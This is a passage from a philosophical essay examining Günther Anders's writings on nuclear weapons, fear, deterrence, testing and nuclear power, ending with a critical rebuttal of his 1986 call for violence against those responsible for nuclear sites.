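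Huie's account was hostile to Eatherly. Time thought Huie browbeat Eatherly, who seemed "more used than using". Three years later another journalist, Ronnie Dugger, corrected several of Huie's claims. Dugger showed, for instance, that Eatherly had cheated so oddly that he was almost sure to be caught. Commentary's *The Eatherly Case*, which compares the three books, finds Dugger the most reliable and Anders guilty of special pleading, since he made Eatherly a martyr on the basis of magazine reports and letters before meeting him. Costello's archival research supports part of this charge. When Anders and Eatherly met in Mexico in 1962 to film an interview, Anders heavily edited the notes Eatherly was to speak from. Anders began a rebuttal of Huie, *Debunking the Debunker*, but never finished it.

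How much this matters depends on what Anders wanted to prove with the case. When a reader pointed out that Bertrand Russell had wrongly written that Eatherly dropped the bomb, Anders conceded the mistake but said that it made no moral difference. He was right about the idea of guiltless guilt, which describes playing a small part in a large operation, whatever the person feels afterwards. The consolation, however, depended on the claim that one man had actually tried to repent what he did. If Eatherly's remorse was partly vanity or partly Anders's own prose, his case does not prove that anyone can repent.

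The affair also shows a weakness in the duty to imagine, since what we imagine can be vivid and still wrong. Before going to Japan, Anders had written verses about Kuboyama and pictured him as a shrimp fisher in a tiny sailboat, which he later admitted was wholly false. Only perception and record-keeping, which Anders held in low regard, can correct such mistakes.

### The courage to fear

Anders wanted people to imagine the end in a way that frightened them. Fear, he wrote, is the imagination of nothingness in concrete form, so widening one's imagination increases one's capacity to be afraid. He rejected the common claim that people already lived in an age of anxiety and called his own time an age of inability to fear. One reason he gave is the division of labour. People learn that the bomb belongs to the politicians and the military, pass from "I may not meddle" to "I need not", and leave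 the fear to another department.

Opinion polls from the time complicate this diagnosis. Costello cites the historian Michael Geyer, who found that most West Germans in the late 1950s rejected nuclear arms and told interviewers that such weapons meant death and annihilation. Anders could answer that telling a pollster this falls far short of fear proportionate to the danger, but by that standard no population could ever count as afraid enough.

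Anders wanted a fear that is fearless, stirring and loving. It is fearless because it excludes fear of those who will call us cowards, stirring because it drives people into the streets instead of under the bed, and loving because it is fear for the whole world and for later generations as well as for oneself. He turned Roosevelt's "freedom from fear" into a demand for the freedom to fear, and the commandment to love one's neighbour into "frighten your neighbour as yourself".

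Hans Jonas, a philosopher of the same generation, also thought fear had a moral purpose. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he proposed a "heuristics of fear". He argued that people recognise an evil more easily than a good, so they discover what they value by imagining its loss. He also argued that where the stakes are highest, they should give a bad forecast more weight than a good one. Jonas saw fear mainly as a way to find out what to protect and to guide decisions, whereas Anders thought he already knew what was at stake and wanted fear to make people act.

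Anders and Jonas had been friends since they met in Husserl's seminar in the 1920s. Drawing on letters in the Jonas archive at Konstanz, Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, reports that before Jonas published a volume of essays in 1974, he apologised to Anders for coming too close to his arguments. The volume recommends a "healthy fear of our own 'Promethean' power". Anders replied that he was proud of Jonas, as a son is proud of his father. The apology shows that Jonas knew Anders's position and saw the resemblance. It makes some influence likely but does not settle which ideas Jonas took from Anders.

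After Chernobyl, opponents accused the anti-nuclear movement of spreading panic. Anders accepted the charge, telling the physicians in 1986, "We even make a profession of it." He held that anyone who sees the danger in the panic, rather than in what people are panicking about, distorts the truth. But in the same speech he denounced the "organized panic" over dwindling oil, which he said governments had used to justify nuclear power. So he approved of panic only where the danger was real. This rule is sensible, but it leaves open whether frightened people do anything useful.

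Research on health warnings offers some guidance. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some frightening and some mild. About 28% of students went for a vaccination when the booklet included a campus map and asked them to plan a visit, compared with about 3% when it didn't. How frightening the booklet was hardly mattered. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles in 2015 and found that frightening messages modestly change what people think and do. They found no conditions in which such messages backfired. The effect was larger when the message told people how to protect themselves, and when it called for a single act rather than a repeated one.

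Anders's appeal has two weaknesses. He asked people to repeat acts daily and for ever, and he told them that no step would make them safe. He saw the difficulty and ended the "Theses" with a maxim for readers paralysed by the likelihood of disaster: if we are desperate, what of it, let us carry on as though we were not. Many campaigners could not carry on. Costello, drawing on the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes the movement's exhaustion in the early 1960s. One activist said, "if we lived in fear of the bomb we couldn't function," and support fell away once the treaty of 1963 had moved the tests underground. Laboratory studies of warnings about tetanus cannot show what would have worked better, but they suggest that the movement needed finite tasks as well as fear.

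### Noah mourns in advance

The 1972 collection contains a fable about how to warn people who have stopped listening. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody believes in. One day he goes into the city in sackcloth and ashes, which custom allows only to someone who has lost a close relative. A curious crowd gathers and asks who has died. He tells them that many people have, and that they are among the dead. When they ask when this happened, he says it happened tomorrow. By the day after tomorrow the flood will have happened and nobody will be left to mourn, so he is mourning tomorrow's dead today. He goes home and takes off his costume, and that evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help build an ark, so that the prophecy may become false.

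The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took this fable as the model for what he calls enlightened doomsaying. He argues that people know a catastrophe may come but do not believe it, because a possibility seems unreal to them until it has happened. He therefore proposes that we treat the catastrophe as our fixed future and look back on the present as if it had already happened, as Noah does. This is paradoxical, since a future that people manage to prevent was never fixed. Dupuy tries to escape the paradox by allowing a small uncertainty: the catastrophe is our fate, but an accident may always postpone it. The charge that prophets of doom present the end as certain fits Anders badly but has more force against Dupuy. Noah's neighbours may also feel cheated if the flood does not come when he said it would, and they may not listen to the next warning.

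Anders wrote that he had published his words to keep them from becoming true, and that nothing is more terrible than to be right. Jonas likewise thought it unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, since it may be to their credit that they were wrong. But every false prophet can make the same excuse, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether a warning succeeded or was mistaken. One has to look at what happened between the warning and the outcome.

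Some warnings can be checked afterwards. Scientists warned in the 1970s that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer. Governments banned the gases, and measurements have since shown that the gases are declining and the layer has started to recover. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that computers would misread the date. Countries that had spent little on repairs came through about as well as those that had spent a lot, which suggests that part of the alarm was false. One of Anders's own warnings passes such a check. He said that test explosions were already harming later generations, and the radioactive strontium in children's teeth did rise with the tests and fall after the 1963 treaty.

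We have no second world to compare with ours, so close calls are the best available evidence about the risk of nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Such incidents show that the danger was real, but not that writers like Anders reduced it. Wittner has argued from government records that public protest made leaders more cautious, which is probably the closest anyone can come to showing that people who acted on such warnings made a difference.

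### Whose business it is

Anders based the duty to speak on the principle that our responsibility must reach as far as the harm we can do. Radioactive clouds cross borders, so everyone now lives within lethal reach of everyone else, and the distinction between neighbours and strangers no longer holds. Fallout also injures people who are not yet born, so our grandchildren are "neighbours in time" and belong with us to an "International of Generations". Even though we do not intend the harm, we know of it, and Anders wrote that carrying on as though we did not know is criminal negligence.

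This is persuasive for fallout, which will injure particular people. It is less persuasive for extinction, because later generations would never exist to be injured. Anders blurred the two cases when he wrote that the fire in our house will spread to the unbuilt houses of the unborn. Jonas addressed the problem by making humanity's continued existence a duty in itself. His imperative, as Grelz quotes it, is to do only what allows genuinely human life to go on. Anders was less interested in foundations. When someone asked what authority stood behind his moral rules, he replied that nobody questions the legitimacy of the fire brigade during a fire. This evades the philosophical question, but the billions of people already alive are reason enough to act against the nuclear threat.

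Anders held that the matter concerns everyone, so he refused to recognise any "clerics of the Apocalypse", people who claim a monopoly of competence over acts that could end the world. He argued that politicians and officers hold their posts through the accidents of the division of labour and can imagine the result of such acts no better than anyone else. In his view, Adenauer only proved his own moral incompetence when he told the physicists not to meddle. Anders added that democracy, if the word means anything, means that citizens have a right and a duty to concern themselves with matters outside their professions.

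Anders's statement that all human beings are equally incompetent is false of technical questions, such as how far fallout drifts or how often warning systems fail. Laypeople cannot answer these for themselves. Anders depended on people who could, and Costello describes how he cultivated eminent scientists as correspondents and allies. His statement is much more plausible of the question whether anyone may stake the lives of everybody else, on which a physicist has no special authority. Questions of strategy, such as whether a smaller arsenal makes war less likely, fall between the two. Specialists know more about these than the public does, but they cannot test their forecasts because nobody has ever observed a full nuclear war. That is a reason to listen to them without letting them make the decision. In practice, the monopoly Anders attacked is more one of command than of knowledge, since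 an American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

Anders's constant "we" can obscure who is responsible for the bomb, a problem he had pointed out himself in 1956. In a passage quoted by the editor of the Spanish "Theses", he calls it absurd and dangerous to say that humanity wanted and made the bomb. Most people did neither, and only three states possessed it at the time. The expression "humanity's suicide" gives those who make the weapon and decide on its use an excellent alibi, because if everyone is an accomplice, nobody in particular is guilty. Anders did not always heed his own warning. In the "Commandments" he calls the possible apocalypse "our work", and in the "Theses" he says that citizens who keep out of the matter risk "collective suicide".

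The two ways of speaking are compatible if one separates responsibility for making the bomb from responsibility for letting others go on making it. Anders drew roughly this line in the 1956 passage. He wrote that a person, however innocent until now, becomes guilty by failing to open the eyes of those who do not yet see. He thus counted the potential victims among the guilty, alongside the potential murderers, but never said how much less guilty the victims are. A farmer who keeps silent and a minister who orders warheads surely do not bear comparable blame, and without some measure of the difference, the minister partly regains the alibi Anders wanted to take away from him.

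## The duties concerning the bomb itself

Most people who speak of the bomb call it a weapon. Anders thought the word was already a lie, because a weapon is a means and the bomb cannot be one. Put together from the "Commandments" and the "Theses", his argument runs:

1. A means dissolves into its end, as a road disappears into its destination.
2. So an end must outlast the means that serve it.
3. No end would outlast the use of atomic bombs, because they would destroy the world in which people have ends at all.
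4. So the atomic bomb is not a means, and therefore not a weapon.

In the "Commandments", Anders adds that every other category would be wrong too, because classifying the bomb treats it as one thing among others and so plays it down. He recommends borrowing from negative theology, which describes God only by what God is not. He also worries that if people take the bomb for one more means, nobody will consult them about making it, just as nobody consults them about making refrigerators, toothpaste or even pistols.

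Step 3 is true only of a war that kills everyone. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and Japan announced its surrender nine days later. Historians disagree about how much the bomb contributed, since the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week, but the end Truman was pursuing certainly outlasted the explosion. In the early 1960s the American army received a portable launcher, the Davy Crockett, whose warhead had about a thousandth of that force. Taken by itself, such a warhead is as much a means as a large conventional bomb.

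Anders opposed "purely tactical" discussion of the bomb because he refused to consider it in isolation. He held that atomic weapons define the political situation and are not just one element of it, as strategists assumed. Firing even a small one is therefore a move in a confrontation that can end in total war. Anders (1986) made this assumption explicit late in life in *State of Emergency and Self-Defense*, an interview he invented with himself. He claimed there that any war between world powers would "automatically" become a total catastrophe, probably within minutes.

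That is a forecast about escalation, and it no longer follows from the definition of a means. There is some evidence for it. In 1983 American officials played a war game called Proud Prophet, in which limited strikes escalated into an exchange that killed about half a billion people. One game proves little, but a serious risk of escalation is reason enough not to fire. Still, to prove that the bomb *cannot* be a means, Anders would have to show that escalation is certain.

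A more modest version of his argument holds even for a limited war. In June 1955 NATO air forces simulated a war in which more than 300 atomic bombs exploded, most of them over West Germany. An estimated 1.7 million Germans would have died and 3.5 million would have been wounded, not counting the effects of fallout. The purpose of such a war was to defend the Germans, so the means would have defeated the end even if the rest of the world had been unharmed. Adenauer wanted this kind of weapon in 1957.

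Even if a means ruins its end, it is still a means, though a bad one. Someone who burns down his house to get rid of mice has used fire for a purpose, though stupidly. Anders also made a simpler claim, that the bomb's damage would be incomparably greater than any possible gain. That is enough to support a prohibition without a theory of categories.

### Deterrence and the quarrel with Jaspers

A government that practises deterrence threatens to use the bomb and hopes never to have to explode it. If the threat works, no attack comes, and that end easily outlasts the means. Anders knew this objection and called those who raised it "more cunning seducers". He replied that nobody has ever made an article solely not to use it. At best, some articles have stayed unused because the threat was enough. Besides, the Americans had already used the bomb twice. In the "Theses" he went further and argued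 that the bomb acts merely by existing, since its existence is uninterrupted blackmail.

In his remark about unused articles, Anders concedes to defenders of deterrence that a threat can be sufficient. But the remark also brings out something they tend to overlook, which is that a threat deters only if the opponent believes someone might carry it out. The government therefore has to build working bombs, train crews and draw up lists of targets. Anders's reply about blackmail is a bigger problem for him because it contradicts his claim that the bomb is not a means. Blackmail is a means of getting people to do something, so if the bomb is in constant use as blackmail, it is a means. The claim about blackmail is the better of the two. It leads to a moral question that no definition can settle, which is whether anyone may secure peace by threatening to kill millions of people who have done nothing.

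The philosopher Karl Jaspers thought the answer might be yes. Jaspers, who had supervised Arendt's doctoral thesis, gave a radio lecture on the bomb in 1956 and expanded it into a long book two years later. He did not favor nuclear weapons, and he hoped people would change how they think. But he believed that while the bomb could end human life, totalitarian rule, which he had lived under until 1945, could end everything that makes life worth living. He thought that anyone who renounced the bomb unconditionally might hand the world to a regime that had kept it. He therefore refused to rule out that people might have to risk everything for freedom.

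Anders disliked the lecture and the book. In April 1958 he asked Arendt to draw Jaspers's attention to a newspaper article he had written the year before, presumably the "Commandments", but Grelz found no evidence that she did. That September he told her that the book sounded as if Jaspers had dictated it and offered only preliminaries to an opinion. He added that physicists scorned it so much that he had almost begun to defend it.

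Anders never fully explains his objection in the letters. He argues it properly in the "Theses", although he reduces Jaspers's position to a slogan, which he also attributes to the defence minister Strauss: only the ability to threaten total annihilation keeps the totalitarian threat in check. Anders points out that the Americans dropped the bomb in 1945 when no totalitarian power was about to overrun them. This is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the threat was necessary in 1959. He also calls the argument a fossil from the years when only the Americans had the bomb, and suicidal once the other side could retaliate. That counts against carrying out the threat, but a defender will say that the prospect of suicide restrains both sides.

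Anders makes a stronger argument when he says that political systems change, whereas an atomic war would rule out any further change. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and the people who had lived under it were alive to see it end. Jaspers could answer that a tyranny over the whole earth, with no free country left outside it, might never fall. Nobody can exclude that. But people under a tyranny can each decide whether their lives are worth living, and extinction takes that decision away from all of them. Jaspers was entitled to risk his own life for freedom, but it is hard to see what entitled him to risk the lives of people who would have chosen differently.

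Anders's last reply is that the threat is itself totalitarian. He says it works by extortion and turns the planet into a single concentration camp with no way out, so justifying it in the name of freedom is the height of hypocrisy. The comparison is unfair to West Berlin, where he made it. Students had helped found the Free University there in 1948 to escape communist control of the old university in East Berlin, and West Berlin depended partly on American threats for its protection. People there could read Anders and vote against the bomb. But he was right that a threat on this scale makes people everywhere hostages, including citizens of neutral countries who never had a say.

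Anders offered little in place of the threat. He wrote that the real enemy is the atomic situation, so those who had regarded each other as enemies must become allies against it. In a passage from 1956 that Blätter quotes, he had even credited the bomb with making people into one humanity, which no religion or empire had managed. This hope gives no guidance on what to do while the other side keeps arming.

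### Explosions that are not experiments

Governments called their test explosions experiments. Anders objected that an experiment has to stay within the walls of a laboratory, and that the tests were meant to go beyond them, since most were supposed to find out how large the blast and the area of fallout could be. Van Munster and Sylvest (2019), in *Appetite for destruction*, a study of Anders's thought on nuclear politics, summarise his view as "testing, in short, was not testing". Anders wrote that the contaminated Japanese fishermen belonged to history, not to a set of results. The explosion that contaminated them, in March 1954, supports his objection. Its designers had expected the force of about six million tonnes of TNT and got fifteen million.

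Anders was not reassured by the laboratories' work on "clean" bombs with little fallout. He argued that a state would use clean bombs only because it had dirty ones in reserve for the final decision. He also saw something absurd in the project, since engineers had made a product too powerful for any conceivable need and were now trying to improve it by making it less effective.

Anders's definition of an experiment is too narrow. Drug trials are experiments even though the patients go home afterwards. They are acceptable because the patients have agreed to them. Neither the fishermen nor the parents whose children drank milk containing strontium had agreed to the nuclear tests. This objection holds whatever the tests are called. By his own criterion, most later tests would have qualified as experiments, because after 1963 they took place underground, where rock held back most of the fallout.

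Anders foresaw how little an end to testing would change. He warned that a state might stop because it had tested enough and making mankind "deader than dead" would be uneconomical. After 1992 the United States went decades without a nuclear explosion, but it used computer models to help keep thousands of warheads in working order.

### The maxims of things

The rule that sums up the others is to have and use only those things whose inherent maxims could become your own, "and thus the maxims of a general law". Anders models this rule on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative. For Kant, a maxim is the principle on which somebody acts, such as "When I need money, I will promise to repay it, although I know I can't." Kant asks whether I could want everyone to act on my maxim. In this case I could not, because if everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them and mine would be useless.

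Anders kept the test but applied it to instruments instead of intentions. He argued that people deal with one another through instruments, and so treat others as the instruments are built to treat them, whatever they intend. A high official in the atomic field who searched his conscience would find nothing particularly evil, but if he examined his instruments, he would find "herostratism on a cosmic scale", a reference to Herostratus, who burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus to become famous.

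Anders changed the wording over the years. The 1956 version, as Grelz quotes it, does not mention a general law. In the "Theses", he adds that people should have only those products whose effects they could answer for as if they were their own deeds. In 1980 he printed a reversed version, which tells people to act so that their maxim could be that of the apparatus they belong to. Grelz treats this as a broader application of Anders's own rule, but it makes better sense as a bitter description of what the technical world demands. The philosopher Konrad Liessmann, whom she quotes, suggests this reading when he says that machines have taken the "ought" from human beings.

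The hydrogen bomb easily fails the test. The officials in charge may want only to deter an attack, but the bomb is built to kill everyone in a city, along with people downwind. Anders wrote that if atomic weapons could speak, they would say that it was all the same to them what they destroyed. Nobody could adopt that as their own principle. The bomb also runs into trouble with the clause about a general law, because a government that keeps the bomb for its security has to accept that every other government may do the same. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz accepted something close to this, arguing in 1981 that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely. The nuclear powers have mostly taken the opposite view. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five of them keep their bombs and promise to negotiate about disarmament, while the other parties agree to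 go without, which is the kind of exception for oneself that Kant's test is meant to rule out.

Things with both good and bad uses are harder to judge. A kitchen knife can cut bread or kill, so it has no single maxim. The makers' intentions don't settle the question either, since a rocket built to launch weather satellites can be modified to carry a warhead. A car is somewhere in between, because careful drivers mean no harm, yet traffic kills more than a million people a year, and most of us accept this so that we can get around. The commandment is therefore clear about the hydrogen bomb, where few readers needed guidance, but offers little help with the harder cases, where people still have to weigh benefits against harms.

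A maxim in Kant's sense is a principle that someone adopts and could reject, so a thing such as a bomb can't, strictly speaking, have one. Anders partly admits this by writing "so to speak" and calling instruments "pseudo-persons". He thought Marxists had seen that industry reduces people to things, but not that the products take over the functions people lose. We can keep most of this without the metaphor by asking what a thing does to people when it works as designed, and whether we would be willing to do the same with our own hands.

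The metaphor also has a drawback. Van Munster and Sylvest explain that Anders worried about people who spoke of new "generations" of bombs, as if weapons developed naturally and nobody should stand in their way. People who come to think of weapons as persons of a sort, with rigid principles of their own, may well become resigned in the same way.

### Never to use it, and never to make it

Anders's readers did not own hydrogen bombs, so for them the commandment was mainly about what to refuse. He thought the blueprints would survive any disarmament, so his goal was never to use the bomb "although we cannot help having it", and he wanted all of mankind to hold this resolve deeply.

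A government that sincerely made the resolution could deter others only if it kept the resolution secret. A promise not to strike first, such as the one China made in 1964, falls short because it leaves the threat of retaliation in place. The closest thing in practice is the "nuclear taboo" described by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald. She argues that American leaders refrained from using nuclear weapons even against opponents who could not retaliate in kind, as in Vietnam, partly because using them had come to seem abhorrent. The taboo may be weak among the public. In a survey of Americans that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, about six in ten approved of a nuclear strike in a hypothetical war with Iran that would kill two million civilians but spare 20,000 American soldiers.

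In an essay on a Hippocratic oath in the 1972 collection, Anders makes a more practical proposal, the "product strike". As Dries and Walker describe it, those who take the oath promise to accept no work before checking whether it contributes, directly or indirectly, to annihilation. They also promise to give up any work that does and to inform others about it. Anders included scientists, whom he accused of hiding behind a false ideal of objectivity.

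Anders doubted his own proposal for an oath. He wrote that basic research is condemned to ambiguity, and that stopping all of it on suspicion might sacrifice the good along with the bad. When Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1938, for example, they were not looking for a source of energy or an explosive, so no oath would have warned them. In 1957, as one of the Göttingen physicists, Hahn could refuse to build bombs because by then he knew what the work was for. The oath is therefore more useful to engineers working from a specification than to people making discoveries.

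Anders also thought it pointless for one person to strike alone. In his 1956 book, he had already said the same of someone who privately gives up radio and television, since that person still lives among people who have not. The case of Joseph Rotblat partly confirms this. Rotblat, a physicist, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, and the work went on without him. But his refusal was also the start of a public life in which he achieved a good deal. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

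According to Dries and Walker, Anders called the essay "pure aporetics", an exercise in setting out difficulties, and hoped for a "hydra of good will", with many groups resisting wherever they had the chance. In a 1979 interview that Costello quotes, Anders spoke admiringly of a few thousand German munitions workers who, unlike the intellectuals, had the courage to strike together towards the end of the First World War.

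### Nuclear power as a weapon

Anders wrote in 1959 that whoever can build peaceful reactors can also make the material for bombs, but he paid little attention to reactors after that until his 1977 speech "Every Nuclear Reactor Is a Bomb". As Costello points out, the speech is about proliferation and does not mention accidents. Anders compared politicians who helped dubious governments acquire nuclear technology with the firms that equipped the concentration camps.

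In the greeting to the physicians, after Chernobyl, Anders rejected any distinction between military and peaceful uses of atomic energy. He said that nuclear power stations threaten all life on earth, and that building and running them is worse than using atomic energy for military purposes. "Killing is killing. Dead means dead," he said, and he judged the stations' supporters worse than Truman because they know what they are doing.

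The claim about proliferation has a basis in fact. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But reactors are not equivalent to bombs. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and only nine have nuclear weapons. Chernobyl killed about thirty workers and firefighters within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths range from several thousand to several tens of thousands. That is a disaster, but nobody has shown how reactor accidents could end humanity. Anders defined his age by the possibility of extinction, so this difference ought to have been decisive for him. His commandment on the maxims of things would have served him better here, because it raises the question of whether people may take electricity for themselves and leave the waste to later generations. That is a serious objection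 to nuclear power, but it is different from the objection to the bomb.

### The call for violence

Anders drew the right to violence from this equation. He came to this view in stages, which Costello traces by drawing on the scholars Christian Dries and Eckhard Wittulski. In 1983 Anders told two young activists planning a candlelight march that they were turning rebellion into a procession, and in an essay that year he called for sabotage of the roads to nuclear sites. He then extended his targets to the sites themselves, and finally to the people responsible for them.

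In the invented interview, published in the environmental magazine *natur* in December 1986, Anders argues that everyone alive is under threat of death and that people under such a threat have a natural right to defend themselves. He says peaceful protest doesn't work against opponents without scruples. He dismisses fasts, flowers for policemen and demonstrations with guitars and hot dogs as "happenings", theatrical events that only pretend to be actions. He thinks even Gandhi chose non-violence for lack of anything better. Asked whether this approval of violence is final, Anders says he hopes not, since counter-violence is a last resort and its only goal is a state of non-violence. But he also says that those who prepare or accept the annihilation of millions have no right to go on existing, and he asks whether people should have met Hitler with peaceful and educational demonstrations.

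Readers had in mind the recent murder of Karl Heinz Beckurts, a nuclear physicist on the board of Siemens. The Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, had killed him and his driver in July 1986.

The replies came out the following year in the paperback *Gewalt, ja oder nein* (Anders, 1987). It includes Anders's interview with the journalist Manfred Bissinger and responses from prominent public figures, among them Heinrich Albertz, a Protestant pastor and former mayor of West Berlin. Anders then added a couple of sharper texts of his own. Bayer (1987) brought the dispute to readers in Argentina with *Günther Anders, el "filósofo de la barbarie"*, whose title puts "philosopher of barbarism" in quotation marks. Wittulski, whom Costello cites, called the reception "Pavlovian", because supporters and opponents alike focused on the word "violence" and ignored the argument that led to it.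 Dries reads the call as an exercise in recognising the machinery that makes mass killing possible, which is generous given that the text denies named groups of people the right to exist.

The argument fails even if Anders is right about the danger. Law and ordinary morality permit killing in self-defence only when an attack is under way or about to begin and nothing milder would stop it. Anders drops the first condition when he says it is enough that the powerful "merely accept" the possibility of our destruction. By that standard, people could attack anyone who imposes a grave risk on others. He had also seen milder means work. In 1978 he took part in the campaign against Austria's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, and a narrow majority voted in a referendum never to switch it on. Costello reports that non-violent disruption helped prevent a reactor at Wyhl, in south-western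 Germany, while at Brokdorf, where militants fought the police, the reactor went into operation. A year after the interview, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap the missiles that the peace movement had protested against. Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed, but Anders had declared such an outcome all but impossible.

The comparison with Hitler fails at the same point. Germans could not vote Hitler out or demonstrate against him, as acknowledged in the interview, and he was already killing millions of people.

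Anders's own philosophy also weakens his case. He had taught that the division of labour turns people into replaceable parts and that destroying single objects achieves little while the type survives. If so, killing a minister or a manager only removes a part that the apparatus will replace. Anders also tells us to adopt only maxims that could become a general law. No one could want a law that permits people to kill whomever they believe to be endangering the world, since believers in other catastrophes would claim the same right. At most, his premises justify using force to stop a particular person from launching a nuclear attack when nothing else would. Few people other than strict pacifists would deny that, and it does not justify force against someone who runs a power station.

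Van Munster and Sylvest, who otherwise admire Anders, call the plea for violence a severe intellectual, moral and political failure. Their claim that he never repeated it is too generous, because he defended it in the 1987 paperback and, shortly before his death in 1992, gave an interview titled "I take nothing back!"
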